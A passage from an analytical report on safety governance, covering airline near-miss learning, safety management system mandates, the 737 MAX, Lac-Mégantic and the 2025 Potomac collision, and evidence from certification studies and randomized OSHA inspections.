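More data helps only if airlines respond to it. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, 2016) examined whether American airlines became safer after accidents and near misses, using data from 1990 to 2007. It compared each airline with itself over time, so that permanent differences between airlines wouldn't distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They didn't improve after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

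An engine fire that the crew puts out, for example, frightens everyone involved. If an aircraft drifts off its approach path and the pilot corrects it, the same people may conclude that their training works. Both flights land safely, but the second could have crashed if a hill had been in the way. The finding is a problem for anticipatory governance because people most need a system to direct their attention to the less alarming events.

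The study covers the years before the shared data system and any American rule on safety management systems. Those reforms may have fixed the problem, since software can search flight data for unstable approaches whether or not they frightened the pilot. The study is worth repeating with data from after 2018.

### What the rules on safety management systems require

The FAA's version of a safety management system (SMS) has the same four components as ICAO's. An airline must name an executive who is accountable for safety, let employees report concerns confidentially, and analyse the risks before it changes its operations, for example by adding an aircraft type or a route. Each airline designs its own system, and FAA inspectors check whether it can find hazards and its controls work.

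The FAA gives an example of a response to a near miss that it calls proactive. An aircraft's tail strikes the runway during take-off, and the crew stops safely. The airline concludes that passengers were probably sitting in the wrong places, which upset the aircraft's balance. It maps every step in loading passengers and calculating weight, finds where mistakes occur, and requires flight attendants to check where passengers are sitting before departure.

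The requirements arrived in stages:

| Date | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 2013 | ICAO brings its safety management standards together in Annex 19 |
| March 2018 | All scheduled US airlines must have an accepted SMS, under a 2015 rule |
| 2023 | The FAA adopts an SMS rule for certain airports |
| 28 May 2024 | An extended rule takes effect for charter and commuter operators, air tours and certain manufacturers |
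| 28 May 2027 | Deadline for charter and commuter operators to declare compliance |

The manufacturers are mainly companies that hold the approved design of an aircraft, engine or propeller and also build it. The rule also covers companies that build under licence and those that license their designs to others (AEA, *FAA expands applicability and revises SMS*, 2024). According to FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations* (2024), the agency was responding to an order from Congress and recommendations from accident investigators, and it also wanted to bring American rules closer to Annex 19.

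All 70 scheduled airlines met the 2018 deadline for safety management systems. The 83% fall was complete a decade earlier, so the mandate could not have contributed to it, although some airlines had adopted parts of such a system voluntarily.

To estimate the benefits of the 2015 rule, FAA analysts reviewed past airline accidents and judged how far an SMS could have prevented each one. This resembles the scoring of the terrain warning, but the judgement is much harder. Experts can work out when a warning device would have sounded. To decide whether an SMS would have prevented a crash, they have to assume that the airline would have noticed the hazard, taken it seriously and chosen a control that worked. Anticipatory measures tend to fail at these same steps, so the estimate assumes much of what an evaluation should test.

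The research is also thin. *SMS Under the Microscope* (Darby, 2013) examines the Australian review by Thomas from an airline's point of view. Of the 37 studies that Thomas kept, 19 used objective measures of safety. Fifteen of those concerned workplace injuries, and most found benefits. The other four dealt with rare catastrophes, which made them the most relevant to airlines, but their findings were not consistent. Thomas also raised the possibility that adding more components to an SMS could make safety worse by taking time away from the few that matter. Darby adds that any improvement may come partly from the attention that a new system brings to safety, whatever the system contains.

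Darby doubts that an airline would agree to give an SMS to half of its operations and withhold it from the rest. Every scheduled airline in the United States had to comply by the same date, so researchers there no longer have a group without one. Charter operators offer a better comparison because some adopted an SMS voluntarily years ago and others have until 2027. Researchers could compare changes in the two groups' accident rates per flight hour if they had each operator's earlier record.

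A helicopter crash in Calabasas, California, in January 2020 shows why such a study would need to check more than whether an SMS exists. The crash killed all nine people on board, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The charter operator had an SMS, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that it had no documented policy or evaluations for safety assurance, the component that checks whether the controls work. The NTSB also recommended that the company join the FAA's voluntary programme, but it declined. The NTSB reasonably takes such cases as support for a legal requirement, though a company that neglects a voluntary system might also neglect a compulsory one unless inspectors look closely.

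### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known recent failure of advance assessment in aviation involved the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software that automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle was too steep.

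Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if the software activated by mistake. They rated the effect in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. That rating helped to justify a design in which one faulty sensor could activate the software. But a faulty sensor would also set off alarms, and Boeing hadn't tested how pilots would respond to both at once. The engineers had listed the hazard but underestimated it, as happened with the Nimrod's hot duct.

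On 28 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia gave false readings, which caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that moved the tail, and they landed safely. The captain's report left out important details, and the airline returned the aircraft to service. The next day the same fault recurred with a different crew, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

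The FAA responded by ordering airlines to remind pilots how to deal with such a fault. Its analysts calculated that, without a correction to the software, the worldwide fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Even so, the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar fault and killed 157 people. The authorities had already foreseen the risk of another crash, based on a recorded accident, a known mechanism and a numerical forecast.

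Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing changed the software so that it compares readings from two sensors, activates only once for each event and can't overpower the pilots. The FAA also required more simulator training for pilots. This correction was thorough, but it was reactive, and so was much of what followed. In 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened the certification of new aircraft and ordered the FAA to require manufacturers to have an SMS, which it did in 2024.

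Congress also asked for an independent review of how the industry looks for new hazards, and the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) is the first of six planned reports. In a briefing to Congress on that report, the National Academies (2022) said that many existing processes examine known concerns in current operations, and that the challenge is to find hazards before they appear in operational data. Pooled flight data are of limited use for this, because an analyst can search millions of flights for a known problem such as unstable approaches, but can't find an untested assumption about pilots in them until a sensor fails.

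The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's way of setting priorities has the same limitation. By 2016 it was using a guideline based on how often a hazard should be expected to cause a fatal accident at the current accident rate, with one in 20 years as a reference point (Commercial Aviation Safety Team, 2016). This is a sensible way to rank bird strikes against runway overruns, but it can't rank a fault in a new design, which has no accident rate until it has caused a crash.

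An SMS at the manufacturer is supposed to fill this gap, since its engineers can question an assumption before the first flight. Boeing had already adopted one voluntarily by January 2024, when a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, killing no one. Workers at the factory had removed four bolts and not replaced them. The following month, a group of experts whose review Congress had ordered after the two crashes reported that Boeing's SMS documents followed the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but that the company hadn't organised the system so that all employees understood their part in it.

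## Railways and airspace: two accidents with warnings on file

The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA), a small company that ran freight trains through Quebec, had an even wider gap between its documented safety management system and its daily work. Canada has required railways to have such a system since March 2001. In July 2013 one of MMA's oil trains ran away and destroyed the centre of the town of Lac-Mégantic, killing 47 people. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, in some of the most closely monitored airspace in the world. In both cases people had recorded signs of danger well beforehand, so the accidents help show what can go wrong between a warning and a decision.

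### The train above Lac-Mégantic

The train carried about 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars. On the evening of 5 July its engineer, who was working alone, parked it on the main track at Nantes, about seven miles uphill from the town. He set seven hand brakes and left on the locomotives' air brakes, which need a running engine to maintain pressure.

The lead locomotive was smoking heavily because a cheap, non-standard engine repair had failed. The taxi driver who collected the engineer noticed oil drops landing on his windshield and asked whether the locomotive should be left like that. The engineer replied that he had told the company and they had agreed to leave it.

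The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) calculated in *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* that the train needed about 146,700 pounds of braking force to stay on the slope. The hand brakes supplied 48,600 and the locomotives' air brakes another 215,500, so the train seemed secure. The engineer should have released all the air brakes to check that the hand brakes alone could hold the train, but he left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test.

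Shortly after he left, the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut down the engine, as the railway's instructions required, and nobody started another. MMA's traffic controller knew that no engine was running but assumed that the hand brakes were sufficient. Air leaked out of the air brakes for about an hour, until their force had fallen to 97,400 pounds. Together with the hand brakes, they now supplied 146,000 pounds, just under what the slope required. The train rolled into Lac-Mégantic and derailed at 65 miles an hour.

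Even the company's minimum of nine hand brakes would not have held the train. The TSB's tests indicated that the engineer would have needed roughly twice as many. Trains had been parked at Nantes before without running away, but a locomotive left running had always kept up the air pressure in their brakes. That record, like the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, was therefore poor evidence of safety.

### What inspectors and supervisors had seen

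Transport Canada, the federal railway regulator, had repeatedly found problems with how MMA secured its trains. In May 2009 it issued a notice about violations of the securing rule dating back to 2005, when cars were left improperly secured in the siding at Nantes. In October 2011 its inspectors found 26 cars in another yard without proper hand brakes. In May 2012 they noted that a crew had left equipment without testing the hand brakes. For five years they had ranked MMA's line through Nantes second or third highest for risk among 27 in Quebec. MMA usually corrected each fault, but similar ones kept appearing.

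The company's own checks looked much more reassuring. From 2009 to 2012, its supervisors recorded 3,789 observations of employees at work, with only 128 failures, or 3.4%. When they checked hand brakes, they usually just counted them. To check the brake test, they had to be there unannounced when the train arrived or read the locomotive's data recorder afterwards. They hadn't done so since 2009, apart from two checks on American employees in 2012, both failures. The engineer had passed all seven of his checks on securing equipment, none of which covered the brake test or took place at Nantes. The low failure rate was a leading indicator, but it mostly measured things that were easy to observe.

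Meanwhile, the operation was becoming more dangerous. In June 2012 MMA added trains that carried only crude oil, and its Canadian shipments of dangerous goods rose 280% between 2011 and 2012. Under the new schedule, crews regularly left loaded trains at Nantes, often for six hours or more. Canadian regulations required railways to have a process for assessing significant changes, much like the management of change procedure in American chemical plants. MMA didn't formally assess the oil traffic. It didn't assess the practice of leaving trains at Nantes either, because it already had rules for securing trains.

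The siding beside the track at Nantes had an inexpensive safeguard called a derail, which forces runaway cars off the rails before they can reach the main line. But MMA used the siding to store other cars.

Because Transport Canada insisted, MMA assessed the risks of one-person crews before extending them to this line in July 2012. The company listed 16 risks but left out the risk of one person securing a train at the end of a shift. The TSB couldn't determine whether a second crew member would have made a difference, so the omission is a flaw in the analysis but not a proven cause of the accident.

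Transport Canada had also foreseen part of the problem. In 2011 its dangerous goods staff identified the growth of crude oil traffic as an emerging issue. They concluded that most of the added risk was where workers loaded the tank cars, and they increased inspections there. The department didn't specifically consider what the traffic meant for a railway with MMA's record.

### A manual nobody had seen

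MMA wrote a safety management manual in 2002. Transport Canada found serious gaps in it in January 2003, and MMA submitted a revised version that September but then left it unused for more than six years. In March 2010, auditors interviewed 14 managers and employees, none of whom had seen the manual, and nobody had translated it into French. MMA said it had been waiting for the department's approval, but the department doesn't approve safety management systems.

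The company promised to implement the system and carry out internal audits by August 2011. It never did the audits, and Transport Canada had no procedure for checking whether railways kept such promises. The department's next audit, in late 2012, covered only accident reporting. It came after a train had blocked a crossing for a long time and the regional office had learned about it from the media. The auditors found four occurrences that MMA apparently hadn't reported. The TSB later found 22 over seven years, so the railway's official record made it look safer than it was.

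Inspectors could act firmly against physical faults, as in 2006, when they restricted trains to ten miles an hour on more than 60 miles of MMA's worst track. They found it much harder to act against a safety management system that existed only on paper. Transport Canada's policy allowed it to prosecute a railway for breaking the regulations but not for deficiencies in its system. Many inspectors in Quebec therefore considered the audits wasted effort, and some felt unprepared to lead them.

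In serious cases the minister could order a railway to correct its system, but this power was also hard to use. The department's Ontario office began preparing an order against another operator, Rail America, in 2007. It gave up five years later, saying it had no authority to make a railway follow its own procedures.

Transport Canada audited railways much more often in some regions than in others. After an initial review in 2003, it audited New Brunswick Southern Railway seven times in ten years and checked whether the company had corrected earlier problems. Over about the same period, its Quebec office completed only three audits of whether safety management systems worked, across four railways. Researchers could use this variation to compare accident rates per train-mile between regions with frequent and infrequent audits. The TSB compared only how the department carried out its audits.

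### The Auditor General's findings

The weakness went beyond Quebec. In November 2013, Canada's Auditor General reported on Transport Canada's oversight in the 2011–12 fiscal year. According to the TSB's summary, the department had aimed to audit each federal railway every three years but had carried out only 26% of these audits. At that pace, a railway would go 11 to 12 years between audits. In almost all cases, inspectors hadn't checked whether railways had made the corrections they promised. About a third of inspectors and two-thirds of managers hadn't attended the available training.

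The Auditor General concluded that Transport Canada lacked the assurance it needed that railways' systems were adequate and effective. A review panel had made a similar criticism in 2007, saying the department seemed to consider a railway compliant if the required processes existed.

The department responded in December 2013 with an action plan that it expected to complete by autumn 2015. By June 2014 it had written procedures for following up audits, and it planned to examine the required parts of every railway's system over a five-year cycle. These audits would be more thorough than before but less frequent than the three-year target the department had missed.

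Wendy Tadros, who chaired the TSB, wanted audits deep and frequent enough "to be sure that safety systems are effective" (Claims Journal, 2014). More audits would show whether railways use their systems, but not whether accidents have fallen. The TSB writes that safety management systems, when combined with inspections and enforcement, are more effective in reducing accident rates, but it offers no comparison of those rates.

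In the news release that accompanied its final report, the TSB (2014) also called for more physical defences against runaway trains. These work even at a badly managed railway, because a device such as a derail will stop a train even if staff don't know the procedures.

Transport Canada acted much faster on the specific hazard after the accident killed people. Seventeen days later, it banned railways from leaving trains with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on a main track and required at least two people to operate them. The crew-size rule became permanent, but the TSB couldn't find the temporary ban on unattended trains in the permanent rules that followed.

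### A helicopter route beside a runway approach

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River on Route 4, a published helicopter route. An airliner with 64 people on board was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The controller asked the airliner's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which brought the plane towards the helicopter's path. The two aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level, killing all 67 people on board. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

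The main safeguard was the helicopter crew's eyesight. Under a procedure called visual separation, pilots who report that they can see another aircraft become responsible for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported having the airliner in sight, but he hadn't positively identified it among the lights. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but one of the helicopter pilots happened to press the transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind".

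Other defences were weak too. The helicopter was above the route's maximum altitude, partly because the Army hadn't made sure pilots understood the possible errors in their altimeters. The airliner was too low for its collision-avoidance system to give instructions for avoiding the helicopter, so the system gave only a general warning. One tower controller was handling both helicopters and airliners during a busy period.

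According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), several sources of data had shown the risk of a collision, and controllers had repeatedly raised concerns. The FAA had placed the helicopter route close to the approach path without any procedure to keep helicopters and airliners apart. It hadn't carried out the regular reviews of the route that its own rules required, and had failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk.

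The Army had evidence that its helicopters regularly flew above the published altitude limit, but its incomplete safety management system didn't detect this. The FAA hadn't designed the route to separate helicopters from airliners, yet most of the Army pilots the NTSB interviewed believed that staying at or below the limit would keep them clear.

Information about the risk was scattered among several organisations. To reconstruct it, investigators reviewed reports from pilots and controllers, the Army's near-miss reports, collision-avoidance alerts and recorded aircraft positions. American airlines already pooled their flight data, but the NTSB found that the FAA, the Army and the industry did not share and analyse data effectively enough to alert everyone to the recurring encounters between helicopters and airliners.

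The NTSB recommended that the FAA and its partners develop standard measures of how close aircraft come to one another. Counting every pair of aircraft within a mile would include many routine flights around a busy airport, but counting only pairs within a few hundred feet may leave too few cases to distinguish a dangerous airport from an unlucky one. Vertical distance also matters, because two aircraft can cross the same point on a map thousands of feet apart. Without a common definition, the Army, an airline and the control tower could all study the same month of flights and disagree about how many encounters were close.

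There was also pressure to keep traffic moving. Visual separation let controllers fit helicopters and airliners into the same small area, and they came to rely on it as the normal method. The NTSB called the airport's arrival rate unsustainable and found that airline schedules regularly strained the tower. Changing the helicopter route would probably have meant fewer landings or longer helicopter flights, and these drawbacks would have been visible every day.

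The FAA imposed temporary restrictions immediately after the collision. On 11 March 2025, the NTSB urged it to close part of Route 4 whenever airliners were using the conflicting runway. Three days later, 44 days after the collision, the FAA permanently closed that section and removed it from its charts. It also barred the use of certain runways during the limited helicopter operations that remained. In its final report, the NTSB made 50 more recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, including a review of all existing helicopter routes.

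### From a record to a decision

Recording a precursor, recognising the hazard behind it and changing the operation are separate steps, often taken by different people. The two cases went wrong at different points:

| Step | Lac-Mégantic | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a precursor | Inspectors noted unsecured cars and a missing brake test | Several data sources indicated a risk of collision |
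| Recognising the hazard | Nobody formally assessed the danger of leaving oil trains on the slope | Controllers repeatedly raised concerns |
| Changing the operation | MMA corrected individual faults but kept parking trains there | The FAA left the route in place |

Better information might have helped at Lac-Mégantic. If supervisors had watched a few brake tests at Nantes, they would probably have seen that crews were relying on the air brakes. Inspectors treated the violations mainly as rule-breaking by one badly run company, and nobody connected them with the oil trains parked above the town.

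More information would probably have achieved less in Washington, because people had already recognised the hazard. The controllers who worried about the route couldn't close it. The FAA had that power, but it also designed the route, ran the control tower and regulated aviation, so no outside regulator could reject its judgement. The NTSB can only recommend changes. An offshore operator in Britain, by contrast, has to convince a separate regulator before it may run a platform.

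A legal duty to respond to warnings would be a partial remedy at best. The FAA was already required to review the route, and MMA to run a safety management system. Someone also has to notice when an organisation misses a review, and have the power to stop the operation until the review is done.

### How many warnings led to nothing?

People who know the outcome of an event tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Accident reports are especially vulnerable to it because investigators start from a disaster and search backwards. In any large organisation, they are likely to find an old memo, a failed inspection or a worried employee.

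The TSB's work on runaway trains lacks the comparison with accident-free sites that Rosenthal and colleagues proposed for chemical plants. Between 2005 and its report on Lac-Mégantic, the board investigated six runaways on small railways, including the one at Lac-Mégantic, and found deficiencies in training, oversight and operating practices every time. Small railways without runaways may have had the same deficiencies. The Auditor General's findings suggest that poor oversight, at least, was widespread, and most of the railways concerned had no accident on the scale of Lac-Mégantic.

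Before the accident, the TSB's specialists thought the regulator was dealing with the failure they later explained, so it was probably less obvious then than it looks in hindsight. In 2010 the TSB put weak safety management in rail transport on its Watchlist of serious safety problems and warned that the regulator's audits weren't always effective. But in February 2012, seventeen months before the train ran away, it rated the response to a related recommendation "Fully Satisfactory" after Transport Canada and a large railway reported progress, and it left the problem off that year's list for railways.

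Warnings can be worth acting on even when most are false alarms. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 equally worrying warnings on file, and one of them will be followed by an accident that kills 50 people. If an effective response costs $20,000 per warning, acting on all of them costs $20 million, or $400,000 per life saved. If it costs $20 million per warning, the total is $20 billion, or $400 million per life saved. An investigator who studied only the accident would find an ignored warning in either case, but ignoring it was clearly a mistake only in the first.

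By this standard, the argument for safer parking at Nantes depends very little on hindsight. The TSB found that one person could apply enough hand brakes in a reasonable time, and a proper test would have shown that seven were too few. The Washington case is harder to judge because closing the route affected military and other helicopter flights, and there may have been similar routes elsewhere. But the FAA was already supposed to review the route. A review would have taken few resources and let the FAA weigh the disruption from a closure before anyone died.

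Researchers could test whether the warnings in Washington stood out by taking flight data from before 2025, removing the airports' names, and having analysts rank the airports by the same measure of collision risk. If Washington ranked near the top, the data had shown an unusual danger there. If dozens of airports had similar risk, the FAA would have had to change operations at all of them to be confident of preventing this one collision.

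## Workplaces: the studies with comparison groups

Ranking airports by collision risk could show whether Washington's warnings stood out, but aircraft collisions are too rare to show how many accidents such warnings could prevent. Ordinary workplace injuries are common enough for a direct test. According to ISHN's *Workplace Safety News* (2026), private employers in the United States recorded 2.3 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers in 2024, while 3.3 workers per 100,000 died on the job. Recorded injuries and illnesses are roughly 700 times as common as deaths.

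Suppose a safety practice reduces accidents by 9%, and researchers compare 500 workplaces that adopt it with 500 similar ones that don't. If each workplace normally has five serious injuries a year, the researchers should expect 2,275 injuries in the first group and 2,500 in the second after one year. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 70, so the effect should be visible. If they counted major accidents instead, and each workplace normally had one every 40 years, they would need more than 70 years of data to distinguish a 9% reduction from chance.

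For this reason, the best causal evidence on preventing accidents comes from ordinary workplaces. But this evidence mostly concerns smaller harms, such as falls and strained backs, and in the American chemical industry, injury rates were a poor guide to the risk of disaster.

### Many studies, few good ones

*The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2005) is a review of the evidence by researchers at the Institute for Work & Health in Toronto. They started with 4,807 studies, of which only 18 met their criteria for relevance. Only nine of the 18 were of at least moderate quality. Four of these examined voluntary systems, and five examined systems required by law in Norway or Canada.

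All nine studies reported positive results. Some found fewer injuries that kept people off work, and two found that workers' compensation premiums fell, by 23% and 52%. However, three of the four studies of voluntary systems each covered a single workplace, and the reviewers suspected publication bias. If injuries fall at half of all workplaces by chance, and only those workplaces publish their results, every published study will be positive even if the system does nothing. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend for or against these systems.

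When Thomas reviewed the evidence for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau in 2012, more studies were available, but most were still weak. None covered railways, although Australian law was about to require every rail operator to have a safety management system with 29 components. The one randomised trial, at 15 manufacturing sites, showed that a programme called Wellworks-2 improved safety management, for example by involving workers more. The researchers didn't measure injuries, so the trial doesn't show whether the programme reduced them.

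In his favourable summary, Thomas tells transport companies that they "should receive a positive return on safety" if they invest properly in a safety management system, but in the body of the review he writes that "a lack of consistency was the only systematic finding". He also says in the summary that several studies found significantly lower accident rates in organisations with certified systems, but he cites two in the corresponding passage of the text. A third study in his table, from Italy, found an average of 7.03 accidents a year at companies with a safety management system and 15.05 at those without, but the companies with a system may already have been safer before they adopted it.

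Thomas defends the systems partly on logical grounds. He points out that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes, and that some safety measures are similarly obvious. For instance, a company has to find out what caused an accident to stop it from recurring. This is a good argument for investigating accidents, but a weak one for a complete safety management system. A parachute has an immediate and almost total effect, whereas the 29 components of a rail operator's system all take up staff time that could go to the others, and we can't establish by logic that the last few are worth having.

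In health care, a recent British review examined 53 publications from Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the Netherlands. Only the Netherlands had a national patient safety programme explicitly based on a safety management system. That programme was associated with improvement in some aspects of hospital safety, but hospitals varied considerably in how they carried it out and in their results. The reviewers didn't formally grade the quality of the publications, so the evidence is modest support at best. Hospitals would be a good place for a stronger study, because medical errors are frequent and a health ministry could introduce a programme in some hospitals before others.

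### Does certification make companies safer?

Robson and colleagues had asked for studies with comparison groups that followed workplaces over time. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, did such a study of OHSAS 18001, an international standard for workplace safety management. To get a certificate, a company has to adopt certain processes and procedures, but it doesn't have to achieve a particular injury rate. Certification is therefore a reasonable test of whether a planned safety management system reduces injuries.

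The researchers combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces.

They dealt with this selection effect in two steps. Through propensity score matching, they paired certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked about equally likely to seek a certificate. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in one group with the change in the other. Imagine the following average numbers of injuries a year:

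| Workplaces | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Typical uncertified | 12 | 10 |
| Matched uncertified | 9 | 7.5 |
| Certified | 9 | 6 |

Certified workplaces have 6 injuries for every 10 at typical workplaces, but more than half of that 40% gap comes from selection. Judging by the matched group, they would have had 7.5 injuries without the certificate, so certification reduced injuries by 20%.

In the real data, Viswanathan and colleagues also estimated a 20% reduction in total injury and illness cases and a 24% reduction in cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties. This is much better evidence than a comparison made only after certification, and it suggests that a written management system can reduce injuries and illnesses, not just attract companies that were already careful.

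The method still works only if the matched groups would have followed the same trend without certification. If a new factory manager replaces the old machinery and also applies for a certificate, the estimated effect of certification will include any injuries the new machinery prevented. Matching on earlier records can't account for a change of manager that coincides with certification. Companies also report their own injuries. A certified company might keep more complete records, which would hide part of a real improvement, or it might discourage embarrassing reports.

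### Inspections assigned by lottery

A lottery avoids the new-manager problem because chance decides which workplaces get the treatment. No government seems likely to assign safety certificates this way, but some have assigned inspections by lottery.

California's safety agency inspected randomly selected firms in hazardous industries. These inspections are a fairly good example of anticipatory governance because they didn't depend on a recent accident, and an inspector looks for hazards and requires the employer to correct them before they hurt anyone. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared more than 400 inspected firms with similar firms that the agency had not selected, using data from 1996 to 2006. According to the US Department of Labor's review of the study, a firm counted as inspected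 if the agency had selected it at random and attempted an inspection.

Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%, according to the researchers' own summary, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). The larger fall in costs could mean that inspections were especially effective at preventing severe injuries, but a few expensive cases can greatly change the total. Levine and colleagues found no evidence that the inspections harmed jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

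The same three researchers then studied a much larger federal programme. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA aimed many of its inspections at workplaces with high injury rates. Each year it surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries and made a primary list of about 3,500 with the highest rates, followed by a secondary list of about 7,000. Most area offices couldn't inspect every workplace on their list, so OSHA's software chose at random which ones to inspect. The primary list had an average injury rate more than five times that of all private workplaces. Many of these workplaces would have improved anyway through regression to the mean, but because the selection was random, this affects the inspected and uninspected groups equally.

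Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. They counted an injury as serious if it caused someone to miss work. The agreement with California looks reassuring, but the trial's funder gives a smaller figure. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports these results from the method to which the researchers had committed in advance:

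| Estimate | Reduction in serious injuries | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of winning the lottery, planned method | 3% | Four years |
| Effect on those inspected, planned method | 4%, or 0.8 injuries | Four years |
| Effect of an inspection, published article | 9%, or 2.4 injuries | Five years |

Part of the difference arises because the 4% figure accounts for the roughly 20% of workplaces chosen for inspection that never got one, but not for the 24% of workplaces not chosen that OSHA inspected within the next three years anyway. Accounting for both means dividing the 3% effect by the actual difference in inspection rates, 56 percentage points, which gives a little over 5%. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the extra year and from changes to the statistical method.

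The planned method deserves weight because Johnson and colleagues chose it before looking at the real results, which protects against picking a method for its attractive answer. They ran 500 simulations with imaginary inspections, which couldn't have had any effect, and selected a method that reliably found none. With that method, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. Arnold Ventures calls the finding "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

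The conclusion that inspections prevent injuries is still fairly secure, because the California lottery also supports it and the two studies used different records. The federal figures came from injury logs that employers reported to OSHA, and an employer who fears another inspection has a reason to leave injuries out. The California figures came from workers' compensation claims, which injured workers have a financial reason to file.

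Inspections would be good value for OSHA even on the smaller federal estimate. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs workers, employers and the rest of society a combined $53,529. If an inspection prevents 0.8 of these injuries, the benefit is about $43,000, nearly 13 times the $3,400 OSHA spends on the visit. If it prevents 2.4, the ratio is roughly 35. Neither ratio includes what employers spend on correcting hazards, so society's return is lower.

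Both lotteries may also understate the benefit. If the possibility of a visit makes every employer more careful, uninspected workplaces improve too, and comparing the two groups can't measure that improvement.

### Predictions or past records?

OSHA chose workplaces based on their past injuries and then sent inspectors to look for hazards, so its programme was partly reactive and partly anticipatory. Johnson and colleagues examined whether OSHA could have prevented more injuries by choosing workplaces differently. Their study comes closest to directly comparing predictions with past records as ways to choose workplaces.

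OSHA's lists relied on old data. Its 2008 list, for example, used injury rates from 2006. The researchers compared OSHA's rule with three alternatives that used the same number of inspections. One chose the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years. Another used machine learning to predict which workplaces would have the most injuries if they weren't inspected. The last used machine learning to estimate where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, since managers at the most dangerous workplaces may not respond to one.

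Because OSHA had assigned inspections by lottery, the researchers could estimate how each rule would have performed over the decade. Almost any large group of workplaces on OSHA's lists included some that it had assigned to inspection and some that it hadn't. The researchers trained their software on a random half of the workplaces in the lottery and used it to rank the other half. Among the workplaces that a rule would have selected, they compared injuries at those assigned to inspection with injuries at those not assigned. They repeated this with 250 different random splits so that the result wouldn't depend on any one split.

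Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a blog post about the study, quotes the results:

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Its actual rule | 1.0 times |
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
| Largest estimated effect of an inspection | 2.2 times |

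All three alternatives would have done much better than the actual rule. Simple averages of past injuries would have achieved three-quarters of the best alternative's gain, and predicting injuries with machine learning would have prevented only about a tenth more injuries than the averages. These results show that OSHA's main problem was how it used the records. In The Regulatory Review, the researchers nevertheless recommend machine learning, and they correctly warn that a bad record does not guarantee that a workplace is among the most hazardous today. Conversable Economist reasonably suggests that regulators might prefer a simple rule that they can explain.

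Averaging injury counts over several years works well because it reduces the role of luck. A workplace that really averages five serious injuries a year will often record three or seven, an error of 40%, so a regulator with one year of data will send many inspectors to workplaces that were just unlucky. Over four years the same workplace should have about 20 injuries, and the typical error falls to 22%.

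Workplace size probably explains some of the gain too. OSHA ranked workplaces by their injury rate, while the software predicted the number of injuries. Suppose a workshop with 50 employees has seven injuries a year, and a factory with 1,000 employees has 80. The workshop has the higher rate, but a 9% reduction would prevent 0.6 injuries a year there and 7.2 at the factory. The four-year average would have had the same advantage if it also counted injuries without dividing by the number of workers, as a variable in the study's appendix suggests it did.

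The software also relied heavily on records. Its inputs included each workplace's serious injuries over the previous four years and its injury rates in each of the previous three, along with its size, industry, past complaints and how promptly it paid its bills. Its predictions explained about 70% of the variation in later injury counts, though some of that variation was easy to predict because large workplaces tend to have more injuries every year. The study therefore compares a simple use of data on past harm with a more sophisticated one, and does not show how well foresight works without any record of harm.

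The size of the gain from machine learning is uncertain. In a 2017 version of the study, Johnson and colleagues used a different algorithm and found that better targeting would prevent 66% more injuries, rather than about twice as many. They later checked whether software trained only on the lists from 2001 to 2006 would have worked on those from 2007 to 2010, as a regulator would need it to. Its benefits were similar to those of software trained on the whole decade. In this check, though, choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries prevented more harm than choosing those with the largest estimated effects, which reverses the order in the table. The margins of error were wide, so the small differences between the three alternatives probably shouldn't influence a regulator's choice.

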